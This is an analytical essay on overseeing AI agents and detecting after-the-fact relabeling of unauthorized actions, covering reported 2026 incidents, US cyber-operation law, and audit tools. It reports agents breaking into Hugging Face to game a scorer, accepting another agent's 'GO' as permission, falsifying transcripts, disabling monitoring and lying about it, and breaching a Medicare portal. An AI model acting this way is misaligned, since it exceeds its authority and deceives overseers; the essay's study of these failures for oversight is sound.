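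In these incidents, some agents acted on permission that no person had given, and one falsely denied what it had done. An overseer of a military agent could face the same problems with far fewer records to check. The incidents are not cases of relabeling, because nobody passed them off as security operations.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Each agent received a piece of software with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of data, called a flag. OpenAI told the agents that no other method would count. It had tried to cut them off from the internet and from each other.

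The test's designers estimated that roughly 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from another safety group, Redwood Research. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

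OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and some that got stuck began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal system. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI.

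The agents worked out how to produce the flags within hours, so they did not need Hugging Face to get them. But they wrongly expected OpenAI's automated scorer to check how each agent had obtained its flag. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could make a forbidden solution look like a permitted one.

In the reasoning that METR examined, the agents that planned to falsify their records wanted their actions to look permitted, as officials do when they relabel an action. But the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not the people at OpenAI.

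Many of the agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. In one example that OpenAI published from the agents' written reasoning, an agent objected to doing unauthorized harm to a real company's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent went ahead, writing "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!", although no person had authorized the attack. If that agent had later summarized its work, it could have accurately reported receiving a go-ahead, and a reader would probably have assumed that a human gave it.

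Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. But more than 90 percent of 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined the attack.

### Missed warnings

OpenAI had several chances to notice what was happening before its agents reached Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The people who later handled the July alert did not grasp its significance |
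| June 27 | A security alert led staff to agents in the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | Another alert revealed that agents had taken control of an internal software service | Staff took the service offline, and tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not know |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
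| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's systems | Staff began stopping the tests but saw no link to Hugging Face yet |
| July 20 | The two companies compared evidence | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, and announced it on July 21 |

The staff who investigated the June alert had traced it to agents using a message board. But in early July, the leaders of the response still did not understand that the agents were communicating, or why that mattered.

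OpenAI now requires software to monitor the written reasoning of agents in tests like this one. It had such monitors in July but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company made the estimate after studying the incident and using what it learned to improve its monitoring, so the real margin might have been smaller.

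Hugging Face's records helped establish who was responsible for the break-in. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had left with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and that the name of an OpenAI server appeared in its evidence. The two companies had collected this information separately, so OpenAI did not have to rely on the agents' version of events. This kind of confirmation would be harder to get if an intelligence agency's agents broke into a foreign telephone company. The company might never learn who had done it, and the agency would be reluctant to contact it.

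### The limits on the outside review

Two METR employees and the Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files. OpenAI chose the period they could investigate, June 26 to July 13, which left out the first signs in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's systems.

The reviewers and OpenAI also agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how well it had investigated, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR wrote that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It accepted no payment but used roughly $400,000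 in free computing credits. It also acknowledged that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some decisions about the text.

Even so, the review had substance, since OpenAI invited the researchers back twice and gave them fuller data after they pointed out gaps. But they relied on what OpenAI supplied, much as the Senate staff who read CIA cables on a CIA network relied on the CIA. State officials may be able to demand more. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported in August that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states had asked it to preserve documents.

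Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report did not include the exact prompt its researchers gave the agents, an omission especially relevant to relabeling. METR's description of the instructions leaves little doubt that the attack went beyond them. In a less clear case, an overseer would need the exact wording to decide whether an agent had exceeded its instructions or followed badly written ones.

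Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI had stayed quiet for weeks about agents that used a German wiki as a message board.

### Routine instructions taken as permission

On October 20, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents weakened the monitoring meant to catch their misbehavior. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, then treated ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

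On October 3 an agent repairing a testing system switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while it searched the company's workplace chat, and it took this as a reason to suppress the alerts. In the other case, which OpenAI discovered on October 6, an agent moving a program to a new setup removed the program's monitor to match an example it was following. It then falsely told the user that it hadn't.

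OpenAI suggested that the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence, in which the agents pushed too hard to finish the job, but said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reported that the company had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

The October 3 case would be difficult to catch by checking dates, because the agent did receive an instruction before it acted. An official could write that the agent had been ordered to suppress messages, and every date in the file would support the claim. A reviewer would find the mistake only by reading the instruction, which concerned a search of the chat history. Officials could similarly claim that an old presidential finding covers a new action.

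The false denial was easier to disprove, because anyone who compared the program before and after the move could see that the monitor was gone. But people would make that comparison only if they distrusted the agent's answer or had another reason to look at the program.

### The Medicare portal

On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending, a task that did not call for hacking. It tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from nearly 100 pages of official emails and text messages.

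OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by August 12, after searching through billions of past agent runs, but it did not tell the Australian government until September 10, almost twelve weeks after the break-in. It sent an email about a "security vulnerability" to an address for public security tips. Services Australia's staff first dealt with the email the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after it arrived.

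The email disclosed that an OpenAI model had read files on the server. But it was presented as a report of a weakness, and Services Australia first checked whether the weakness existed. An email to senior officials announcing a break-in by a foreign company's AI system would probably have reached the prime minister's office sooner. The way the email was labeled and where it was sent delayed the news, even though nothing in it seems to have been false.

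Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach about two weeks after the email and criticized OpenAI's response, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). The agent had reached non-public files, but Albanese said no one believed at that stage that it had accessed personal information (*OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, SBS News, 2026). The dates became public because a minister released the government's correspondence to parliament in November, after Senator Fatima Payman asked for it.

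### What an agent's own account is worth

These incidents suggest that overseers should check an agent's claims about its permission rather than accept them as evidence. One OpenAI agent accepted another agent's claim that an action was authorized, one applied a real instruction to something it didn't cover, and one denied an action it had taken.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intentions, collected mainly for a risk report covering February and March 2026. In 25 of them, the agent both overreached and deceived. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection.

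These numbers do not measure how often agents misbehave, because METR chose the incidents because they were interesting and had no count of the times agents behaved properly. Of the 24 incidents from public documents, 21 were in Anthropic's reports on its own models, possibly only because Anthropic published more detail than its competitors.

In the 44 cases METR collected, no agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR thought routine monitoring could catch all of them. METR compiled that count before the Hugging Face break-in, and the finding is now out of date. In July some agents had learned to falsify parts of their transcripts, and in October OpenAI reported agents that had disabled monitoring.

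METR found clear evidence of false entries in at least 96 of the Hugging Face transcripts, or about 7 percent. In one, an agent appears to run a simple command and receives a result that the command could not have produced. All the examples the reviewers found were small, obvious tests of the technique. The reviewers looked for subtler falsification and found none, but could not rule it out. Even a complete transcript may therefore be wrong about what an agent did, if the agent could interfere with the system that recorded it.

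An agent's written reasoning can still be very useful, particularly when it counts against the agent. Several agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorized, and they had no apparent reason to make that up. If a military agent logged a similar note about a target and an official later wrote that the orders had covered it, the note would be a good reason to ask to see the orders. A note calling the target authorized would deserve much less weight, since the agent might have relied only on another agent's "GO".

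This kind of evidence may become scarcer. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

AI systems that review transcripts can also fail to report deception clearly. METR's researchers had too many long transcripts to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave the change an innocent description. The AI reviewer's summary did not make clear that the agent had acted deceptively.

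METR then asked a second AI reviewer to examine the same episode. It suggested that the first reviewer might have made the behavior sound too worrying, because the agent had approval from the message board and possibly from the code's owner. The board's approval meant only that other agents had agreed. METR found no sign that either reviewer had deliberately understated the deception. Still, the second reviewer's account came close to relabeling, because it described an unauthorized act as approved in material that people were using to find out what had happened. METR's researchers caught the error because they had gone back to the episode and knew who was on the board.

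### How an accident could become an operation

OpenAI could not have claimed that the attack on Hugging Face was an authorized security operation, because the company has no legal power to authorize one. A government agency may have that power, and since August a private company working for the US government may be able to share in it.

On August 12, 2026, President Trump signed the White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), which created a program for American companies to conduct cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. The companies may secretly enter computer systems to collect information and disrupt or destroy systems and data. They act under the control of the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security.

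Breaking into someone else's computer is normally a federal crime. The law exempts lawfully authorized investigative, protective or intelligence activity by a law enforcement or intelligence agency, and the memorandum describes the program in nearly the same words. Approval can therefore determine whether an operation is lawful, so people who discover they acted without it have a strong reason to want it.

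The memorandum does not mention AI agents. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* notes that the memorandum does not exclude them either, and argues that the administration is probably open to their use. The article also cites June reports that Anthropic was helping the NSA use one of its most capable models for offensive cyber operations. It is therefore reasonable to expect AI agents in the program, though no public source shows that any company has used one there.

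Two executive directors, one from each department, must review every operation proposed under the program, and the company needs written approval before it acts. The directors may not approve an operation likely to cause death or serious injury, or one that would amount to a use of force under international law. The Justice Department must review activity directed at Americans. The departments may also require a company to post a bond of at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract.

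The memorandum also requires a company that discovers it has exceeded its approval to stop, follow procedures that limit what it does with the data, and immediately notify the program's coordination center, which notifies the Justice Department. The memorandum's examples all involve Americans or computers in the United States, but the requirement covers any activity outside the approved limits. If a company complied honestly, an AI agent's intrusion into a foreign telephone network would lead to a dated report of the mistake.

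The program covers operations against foreign groups that commit cyber-enabled crime against the US government, Americans or US interests. A group does not qualify if it is an institutional part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under one's direction, but officials are to assume that it is neither unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. A gang that takes some orders from a foreign ministry and also robs American companies could therefore qualify.

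This presumption has a practical basis, since ties between hackers and governments are often murky and officials could rarely prove that a group had none. But it also lets officials treat a lack of intelligence as support for the label. The public text does not specify how hard anyone must look for a government connection, or who decides whether the intelligence is clear. A classified annex contains rules for choosing targets and may cover these points. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, published soon after the memorandum, concluded that it lacked key details that would "make or break the effort".

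The following scenario is an inference, since no public evidence suggests that anyone has used the program to disguise an accident. Suppose a company has written approval to spy on a criminal gang, and its AI agent also breaks into a telephone company whose network the gang uses. Reporting the mistake could cost the company its bond and embarrass the officials who approved the operation. Without backdating anything, they might instead write that the telephone network was part of the gang's infrastructure and that the original approval had covered it.

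The presumption would not make the telephone company a criminal group, because officials would still need some basis for connecting it to crime. The presumption would be more useful to them if the agent had entered the systems of hackers with unclear ties to a foreign state. Officials could call the hackers a criminal group after the intrusion and rely on the lack of clear intelligence to the contrary. An overseer could test that claim by asking when anyone first put the hackers on a list of approved targets.

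A false label would in some ways be easier to detect in the program than in many military operations, because each operation should have its own written approval. But the people who hold the approvals also receive the reports. The directors must send an annual account of the program to the president's homeland security adviser and the National Cyber Director, and the memorandum does not require any report to Congress.

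### When Congress must hear of a cyber operation

The U.S. Code separately requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees of sensitive military cyber operations within 48 hours. The rule covers offensive operations, and defensive ones outside the Pentagon's own networks, if the armed forces carry them out against a foreign country or terrorist organization with which the United States is not openly at war.

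The risks that can make an operation "sensitive" include political retaliation, unwanted detection, and harm to other systems. The Secretary can also choose to report other operations. Covert actions are exempt because they have their own rules under Title 50.

This rule doesn't fit an agent's accidental break-in well, but it could apply if officials later falsely describe the break-in as an authorized military operation. That description implies that someone intended the break-in, and the 48-hour deadline may already have passed. A committee that hears this could ask for the notice. If there was none, it could ask for the risk assessment that had made a notice unnecessary and check whether anyone had written it before the agent acted.

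Officials could explain away the contradiction by saying that the break-in was intelligence collection, which has different reporting rules, or that the risks were low. Either explanation would commit them to a more specific account, which the committee could compare with the orders and the logs.

The August program probably falls outside the 48-hour rule, since the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security run it and the armed forces do not carry out its operations. Officials could also argue that it is not covert action, because the definition excludes traditional law enforcement activities. It is debatable whether secret hacking by a private company counts as "traditional" law enforcement, and an intelligence agency that took part might still have to inform the intelligence committees. But if the executive branch's lawyers accepted the argument, a company's AI agent could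 break into a foreign network without anyone having a clear legal duty to tell Congress within days.

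## What overseers would need to see

An overseer who learns of an AI agent's break-in later can still check how officials labeled it, even if no law requires a prompt report. The overseer needs records made at the time of the break-in, and someone outside the unit must hold copies. The telephone company example, whose dates and details are all invented, shows which records matter.

### One break-in, followed through the records

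On March 1 a general signs an order that lets an AI agent survey network A, which belongs to a foreign defense ministry. The order lists the ministry's addresses. At 2:14 a.m. on March 9 the agent uses a password it found in network A to enter network B, which belongs to a telephone company, and copies some files. On March 11 an official writes a memo saying that the order covered network B.

| Record | Who should hold a copy | What a mismatch would show |
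|---|---|---|
| The signed order, its target list and any amendments | The general's office and the inspector general | If network B is missing, the order did not approve the entry |
| The instructions and permissions that operators gave the agent | The unit and the inspector general | If they include network B but the order does not, the operators widened the mission |
| The agent's action log | An office outside the unit, on a system the agent cannot change | If the agent entered before anyone approved it, the approval was late |
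| Traffic records from the agency's own network equipment | Network security staff | If they show connections that the log lacks, the log is incomplete |
| The risk assessment made before the operation | The planners and the general | If it ignores network B, the planners probably did not expect the agent to go there |
| The notice to overseers | The committee that received it | If it mentions only network A, the agency has changed its account |
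| The legal memo and its drafts | The lawyers' office | If the first draft dates from March 11, the argument came after the act |

Suppose the general's copy of the order lists only network A and has no amendments, but the log and the traffic records both show the agent in network B on March 9. The memo is then false, and the overseer can tell the committee that nobody had approved the entry under that order, even without knowing whether the memo's writer lied or misread the order.

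The unit might then produce an amendment dated March 8 that adds network B. If the general's office recorded it that day, the memo is true. If the only copy is in the unit's own files, the overseer should ask the general about it and find out when the file was created. The overseer should therefore get the general's copy of the order before asking the unit to explain the memo.

The agent might also have logged at 2:13 that an operator had confirmed network B was in scope. The overseer would look for the operator's message. If there isn't one, the agent may have misread an earlier instruction or accepted another agent's claim, as one OpenAI agent did in July.

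Some of these records may not exist. Under the U.S. Code, whether the Pentagon must give Congress a 48-hour notice can depend on a "political military assessment" of the risk of retaliation, so planners should have written one for many operations. But a survey may never lead to a notice. In *The Bloody Nose*, Ali (2019) argued that the 48-hour rule would not change the oversight of some cyber operations that prepare for conventional ones. The defense committees might then learn of network B only in a quarterly briefing, which officials could base on the March 11 memo.

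A late legal memo is weak evidence of relabeling by itself, since lawyers sometimes write up their reasons after a properly approved operation has begun. It is stronger evidence if its account of the facts differs from the order or the log.

### An order too broad to check

Now suppose the order covers network A "and any other network needed to understand it", and the ministry's calls pass through the telephone company. The overseer can still prove that the agent entered network B on March 9, that nobody had considered the company beforehand, and that the official wrote the memo two days later. But none of this contradicts the order, because it covered networks nobody had thought of yet.

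No record can settle whether the memo is true, because that depends on what "needed" means, and the officials who wrote the order will say it means what they intended. An overseer could ask lawyers whether the general had the legal power to sign such an open-ended order. The overseer could also check how officials had applied the phrase before. If they had considered 500 networks and never found one that fell outside the order, the phrase was probably not limiting anything.

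Officials have to prevent this problem before the agent starts. They can list the networks it may enter, or require it to stop and ask when it reaches one not on the list. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which the cybersecurity agencies of five allied countries issued in April, supports the second approach. It warns that an attacker can exploit a system that checks an agent's permissions only when it starts up, not each time it acts. The guidance is about attackers, but repeated checks would also help against relabeling. Each new network would require a dated decision, which officials could not easily replace with a memo.

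### A log that shows when someone has changed it

A tamper-evident log relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters called a hash, or digital fingerprint. The same text always produces the same hash, and changing even one comma produces a completely different one. If the function is sound, nobody can realistically write a second text with the same hash.

The log's software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the fingerprint of the entry before it:

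$$h_i = H(\text{entry}_i,\; h_{i-1}),$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $h_i$ is the fingerprint of entry number $i$. Changing an entry therefore changes its own fingerprint and every later one. In this invented log, an official has added a false approval at 2:12. Real fingerprints are much longer.

| Time | Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:10 | Finds a password in network A | 7c1e | 7c1e |
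| 2:12 | Receives approval to enter network B | (no entry) | 03d8 |
| 2:14 | Enters network B | b94f | 5a70 |
| 2:31 | Copies files from network B | e206 | c18b |

The chain alone does not stop an official who controls the whole log, because that official can recalculate all the later fingerprints so that the altered version looks consistent. But suppose the system had automatically sent its latest fingerprint, e206, to the inspector general at 3:00 a.m. Anyone who recalculates the altered log will get c18b instead, so the log must have changed after 3:00. The official could have avoided detection only by inserting the entry before then, so the system should send fingerprints often.

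The inspector general can hold the log's fingerprint without reading the log. The fingerprint reveals practically nothing about the contents, so even a court clerk without a clearance could keep it. The system should send fingerprints on a fixed schedule, because irregular timing might reveal when the agent was busy.

The same method works for paperwork. If the general's office had to deposit a fingerprint of every order and amendment when the general signed it, an amendment dated March 8 without a matching fingerprint from that day would need explaining. This might catch more relabeling than protecting the agent's log would, because officials are more likely to write a false memo than to edit a log.

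A tamper-evident log can't prove that its entries are true. If the agent itself had written "Receives approval to enter network B" at 2:12, the chain would have preserved the false entry. The log also can't prove that it is complete. The chain would reveal a deleted entry, but not an action that went unrecorded because an agent or operator turned off the recording or used a tool that the log doesn't cover.

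The allied guidance describes two hypothetical incidents that show these limits. In one, an attacker gives orders through a company's purchasing agent, and the resulting logs "appear legitimate" because they show a trusted agent at work. In the other, an employee asks an agent to install a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them. An organization can prevent the deletion by denying the agent access to the logs, but it can detect the hijacked agent only by checking where the orders came from.

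Just Security recommends "tamper-proof" logs for the August program of private hacking. A hash chain cannot make a log tamper-proof, because it lets an outsider detect changes but does not prevent them.

### How much a random audit can find

An overseer can also draw actions at random and check each one against the original orders. If a fraction $p$ of all actions carry false labels, and the auditor checks $n$ of them and recognizes every false label, the chance of finding at least one is

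$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 1 percent and there are 300 checks, the chance is about 95 percent. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as these variations show.

| Situation | Chance that 300 checks find a false label |
|---|---|
| 1 percent of labels are false, and the auditor recognizes all of them | About 95 percent |
| 1 percent are false, and the auditor recognizes half of them | About 78 percent |
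| 0.1 percent are false, and the auditor recognizes all of them | About 26 percent |
| One label in 10,000 is false | About 3 percent |

The auditor needs a full list of actions to sample from, including those in secret compartments. Suppose agents took 10,000 actions and officials relabeled 100 of them. A compartment unknown to the auditor holds 500 of the actions, including 90 of the relabeled ones. The auditor's list then has 9,500 actions, only 10 of them relabeled, and the chance of finding one falls from 95 percent to about 27 percent. If all 100 were in the compartment, the chance would be zero however many actions the auditor checked.

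A unit that hides an operation will leave it off the list, so the auditor needs an independent way to check whether the list is complete. Computing records might help, because AI agents use a lot of computing power. The office that runs the data center could report how much each unit used without revealing what for. If the listed operations accounted for only 80 percent of a unit's usage, the auditor could ask about the rest. A similar check might have revealed the database that the NSA's compliance office had never audited.

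To recognize a false label, the auditor also needs the general's copy of the order, enough technical knowledge to identify the network, and enough legal knowledge to tell whether the signer had the power to approve the entry. The memo about network B would look fine to anyone who had not seen the target list.

The auditor should also decide carefully what counts as an action. An agent can log thousands of trivial commands in an hour, so a random sample of commands would mostly contain ones that nobody had any reason to mislabel. It would be better to count each entry into a new network as one action and sample from those.

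If 300 random checks find no false labels, the auditor can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 percent of labels are false, but among a million actions that could still leave nearly 10,000. Random audits can detect frequent mislabeling but are likely to miss a single break-in. To find one, software could compare every network the agent entered with the approved list, as the NSA eventually did with telephone numbers. Pattern tests like those British officers used on raid reports can help an auditor choose which units to examine more closely.

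### Seventy-two hours' notice

A committee that already had a dated description of the target could contradict the March 11 memo without asking the agency for anything. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes a notice that would provide such a description. It would cover AI systems that can start offensive cyber operations without a human approving each one, if the operations could affect civilian infrastructure. Within 72 hours of authorizing such a system, the government would have to tell a legislative committee what the targets were and what side effects it foresaw. It would also have to confirm that officials had identified who was responsible and assessed whether the operation was proportionate.

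The committee could hold a closed session to question the people who did this internal review. Malik and colleagues argue that officials can easily write a false notice but would find it much harder to keep up a false story under repeated questioning. They say they know of no direct test of this idea in classified oversight.

In the example, the notice would be due by March 4, five days before the agent entered network B. But if the agent had entered it an hour after the general signed the order, officials would have had almost three days to add network B to the notice. Congress could prevent that by requiring the notice before the agent starts. A survey alone might also fall outside the rule, which covers only offensive operations.

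Malik and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the proposal. The duty to notify depends on an internal finding that a commander is responsible for the system, so officials could avoid the duty by never making the finding. Malik and colleagues would therefore attach the duty to the authorization.

Malik and colleagues also scored oversight committees in six countries on their power to access secrets, compel evidence, meet in closed session, publish findings, and oversee AI or cyber operations. Five of the six have some legal access to classified material and can meet in secret. But the researchers concluded that at most one country, the United States, has committees that could lawfully receive the proposed notice today. Australian law, for example, bars its committee from reviewing particular operations. French law bars its committee from seeing current operations and the government's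 instructions for them, which would include the order an overseer needs.

This conclusion seems too strict for Britain. Malik and colleagues rely on a rule in the Justice and Security Act 2013 that keeps the British committee out of ongoing operations, but the Act also lets the committee consider information the government volunteers. The committee could therefore lawfully receive a notice, though it could not demand one. The scores are also a rough guide. When Malik and colleagues had three copies of a language model repeat the scoring, the copies mostly agreed with one another, but their scores exactly matched the originals only 53 percent of the time.

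Their account of American law also omits two notice requirements. They write that Congress learns of military cyber operations only through quarterly briefings, and contrast this with the 48-hour notice it receives of raids to kill or capture particular people. But Congress must also receive 48-hour notice of sensitive cyber operations. The section of the U.S. Code that provides for the quarterly briefings mentions this requirement. A separate rule requires the same notice when the military uses an approved cyber weapon. Their complaint is still partly right, because neither notice is due when officials authorize an operation, and a survey may not require either.

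Some of the historical claims are also doubtful. Malik and colleagues state that no legislature has ever reviewed the authorization of an autonomous cyber weapon in advance, but the public would probably not know if one had. They rely on a journalist's book for their claim that no congressional committee heard beforehand about Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment. The journalist could easily have missed a secret briefing for a few leaders. They also describe the Chinese hacking campaign Volt Typhoon as driven by AI, but they cite no evidence that the hackers used AI, and the technique they describe, using software already on the victims' computers, does not require it.

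None of this undermines Malik and colleagues' best idea, which they take from Canada. A Canadian minister can block a review of an ongoing operation if the review would harm national security, but must give reasons, and the block ends when the operation does. Malik and colleagues would also require the government to hand over the authorization record at the start. The government could then delay the committee's questions but could no longer rewrite the record before the committee saw it.

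### Laws, monitors and witnesses

In her Just Security essay, Deeks suggests that Congress model a law for high-risk national security AI on the covert action statute. Such a law could extend the ban on retroactive findings in § 3093 to military operations that use AI agents. It would also need a rule on how specific an approval must be, which § 3093 lacks. Without one, officials could sign the broader version of the March 1 order.

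Deeks also proposes a joint congressional committee on AI with permanent staff. This committee would be useful if it could see both military and intelligence operations, however they were labeled. But if the existing committees refused to share their access, officials could tell the new committee, as they can tell the existing ones, that an operation was another committee's responsibility.

She hopes that allies and technology companies will also restrain the government. An ally might have its own copy of a message or see the agent's traffic cross its networks, and either would be excellent evidence. Companies are less promising sources of evidence because government contracts often require them to keep no data, as Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out.

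Forethought, a research organization, proposes requiring agencies to log their use of AI comprehensively and making the logs federal records, so that a unit would find it harder to delete them legally. Investigators might also need to know which version of the system produced a log. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each AI system, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. He designed it for ordinary agencies whose decisions people can challenge in court. Secret operations are rarely challenged that way, but an inspector general could use the same dossier.

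Forethought also suggests software that automatically reports suspicious AI behavior to a court or congressional committee. This could be very valuable because the unit would not decide whether to report itself. The software could easily check whether an agent entered a network that is not on its list. But if another AI system had to judge what was suspicious, it might accept a false excuse, as an AI reviewer did in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. False alarms are also a problem. If the software wrongly flagged one action in a thousand, a million actions would produce 1,000 false reports, far more than a small committee staff could investigate.

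Forethought also wants Congress to make it easier for national security whistleblowers to talk to lawmakers. A witness can reveal an operation that is missing from every list, which no audit can do. But automation leaves fewer potential witnesses, and each may see only part of the evidence. A network technician may know that the agent entered network B without knowing what the order authorized. The reform would work better if a few people outside the unit routinely saw both the orders and the records of what the agent did.

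In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) treat the AI agent as a possible culprit. The US government already watches for employees who might misuse their access to secrets, but most of its rules define such an insider as a person. Pistillo and colleagues propose testing AI models in realistic conditions, monitoring them continuously and withdrawing their access after certain kinds of misconduct. They call the risk from AI "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. This goes too far, because investigators can question an employee under oath and prosecute one who lies, but they can't do either with a model.

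Monitoring by a security office would still create a record of the agent's behavior that the unit did not control. This would help most when the false claim starts with the agent, and less when an official writes a false memo, because the monitors would be watching the software rather than the official. It could also tempt a unit to blame a "rogue" agent for something an operator had told it to do, so investigators would need to keep the operator's instructions as well.

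Just Security's proposals for the August program also include real-time monitoring, a way to shut agents down and a narrower set of targets. The proposal that most directly addresses relabeling would require the program's coordination center to pass any report of an operation that exceeded its limits to the congressional committees on defense, intelligence, justice, homeland security and foreign affairs. The August memorandum does not require this.

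Just Security also recommends stronger penalties for negligent companies. That might backfire, because a company that expects a large fine for its agent's mistake has more reason to call the mistake a security operation. A better rule would punish concealment much more severely than the mistake itself and reduce penalties for companies that report promptly.

The allied guidance is stricter than any of these proposals. It advises organizations to use AI agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The NSA, which co-issued the guidance, encouraged defense organizations to apply it (NSA, 2026). Yet Pistillo and colleagues report that the Pentagon now has AI models on classified networks and lets staff build agents that work with some of its most sensitive unclassified data. An agent that breaks into foreign networks is plainly outside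 what the guidance recommends, but the guidance is only advice, so overseers cannot enforce it.

### The overseers in late 2026

Several of these remedies rely on inspectors general, whose position has weakened. On January 24, 2025, President Trump fired 17 of them by email, citing "changing priorities". AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump* reports that the Pentagon's inspector general was among those fired and that only two cabinet departments kept theirs.

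The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and a substantive reason. That September Judge Ana Reyes declined to reinstate eight of those dismissed, even though Trump had not given the notice. According to Government Executive (2025), she called this "a statutory violation, not a structural breach". The offices still exist and keep their legal right to records, but their new leaders know that a president can remove them without notice and that a court might not reinstate them. House Oversight Democrats (2025) warned that inspectors general were losing timely access to agency information. That is the opposition party's account, but delays would matter because they could give officials time to alter the files.

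The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is in worse shape. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving one Republican and no quorum, according to Midpage's *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2025). Two of the three sued. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reported that Judge Reggie Walton, who had dealt with the NSA's alert list in 2009, ruled their removal illegal. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended that ruling. Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reported that the court then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided whether Trump could fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission.

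The Supreme Court decided that case in June 2026. According to Caputo, it overturned a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the leaders of expert agencies from removal. The ruling probably makes it harder for the board's former members to win, although they can argue that a board that reviews and advises differs from one that regulates companies.

Even with all its members, the board could not do what these proposals require. Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, written before the firings, notes that the board had 25 staff at the end of 2023, only one of whom it identified as a technologist. The board also has no authority over covert operations. The article recommends a larger body to oversee all national security AI. Agencies would have to tell this body about every system they used or planned to use, which could give an auditor the start of a complete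 list.

Congress's position has improved more than any other overseer's. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 House seats (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). They will control the committees' subpoenas from January. In *Democrats retake House majority after 4 years* (2026), CBS News expects a clash with the administration over oversight. In *After Good Faith*, Curlee (2026) urges the new Congress to demand answers about the administration's treatment of the intelligence agencies.

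The administration can resist subpoenas for months, and the Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities they would need to override a veto. Forethought suggests adding new rules to the annual defense and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass and which a president is more reluctant to veto.

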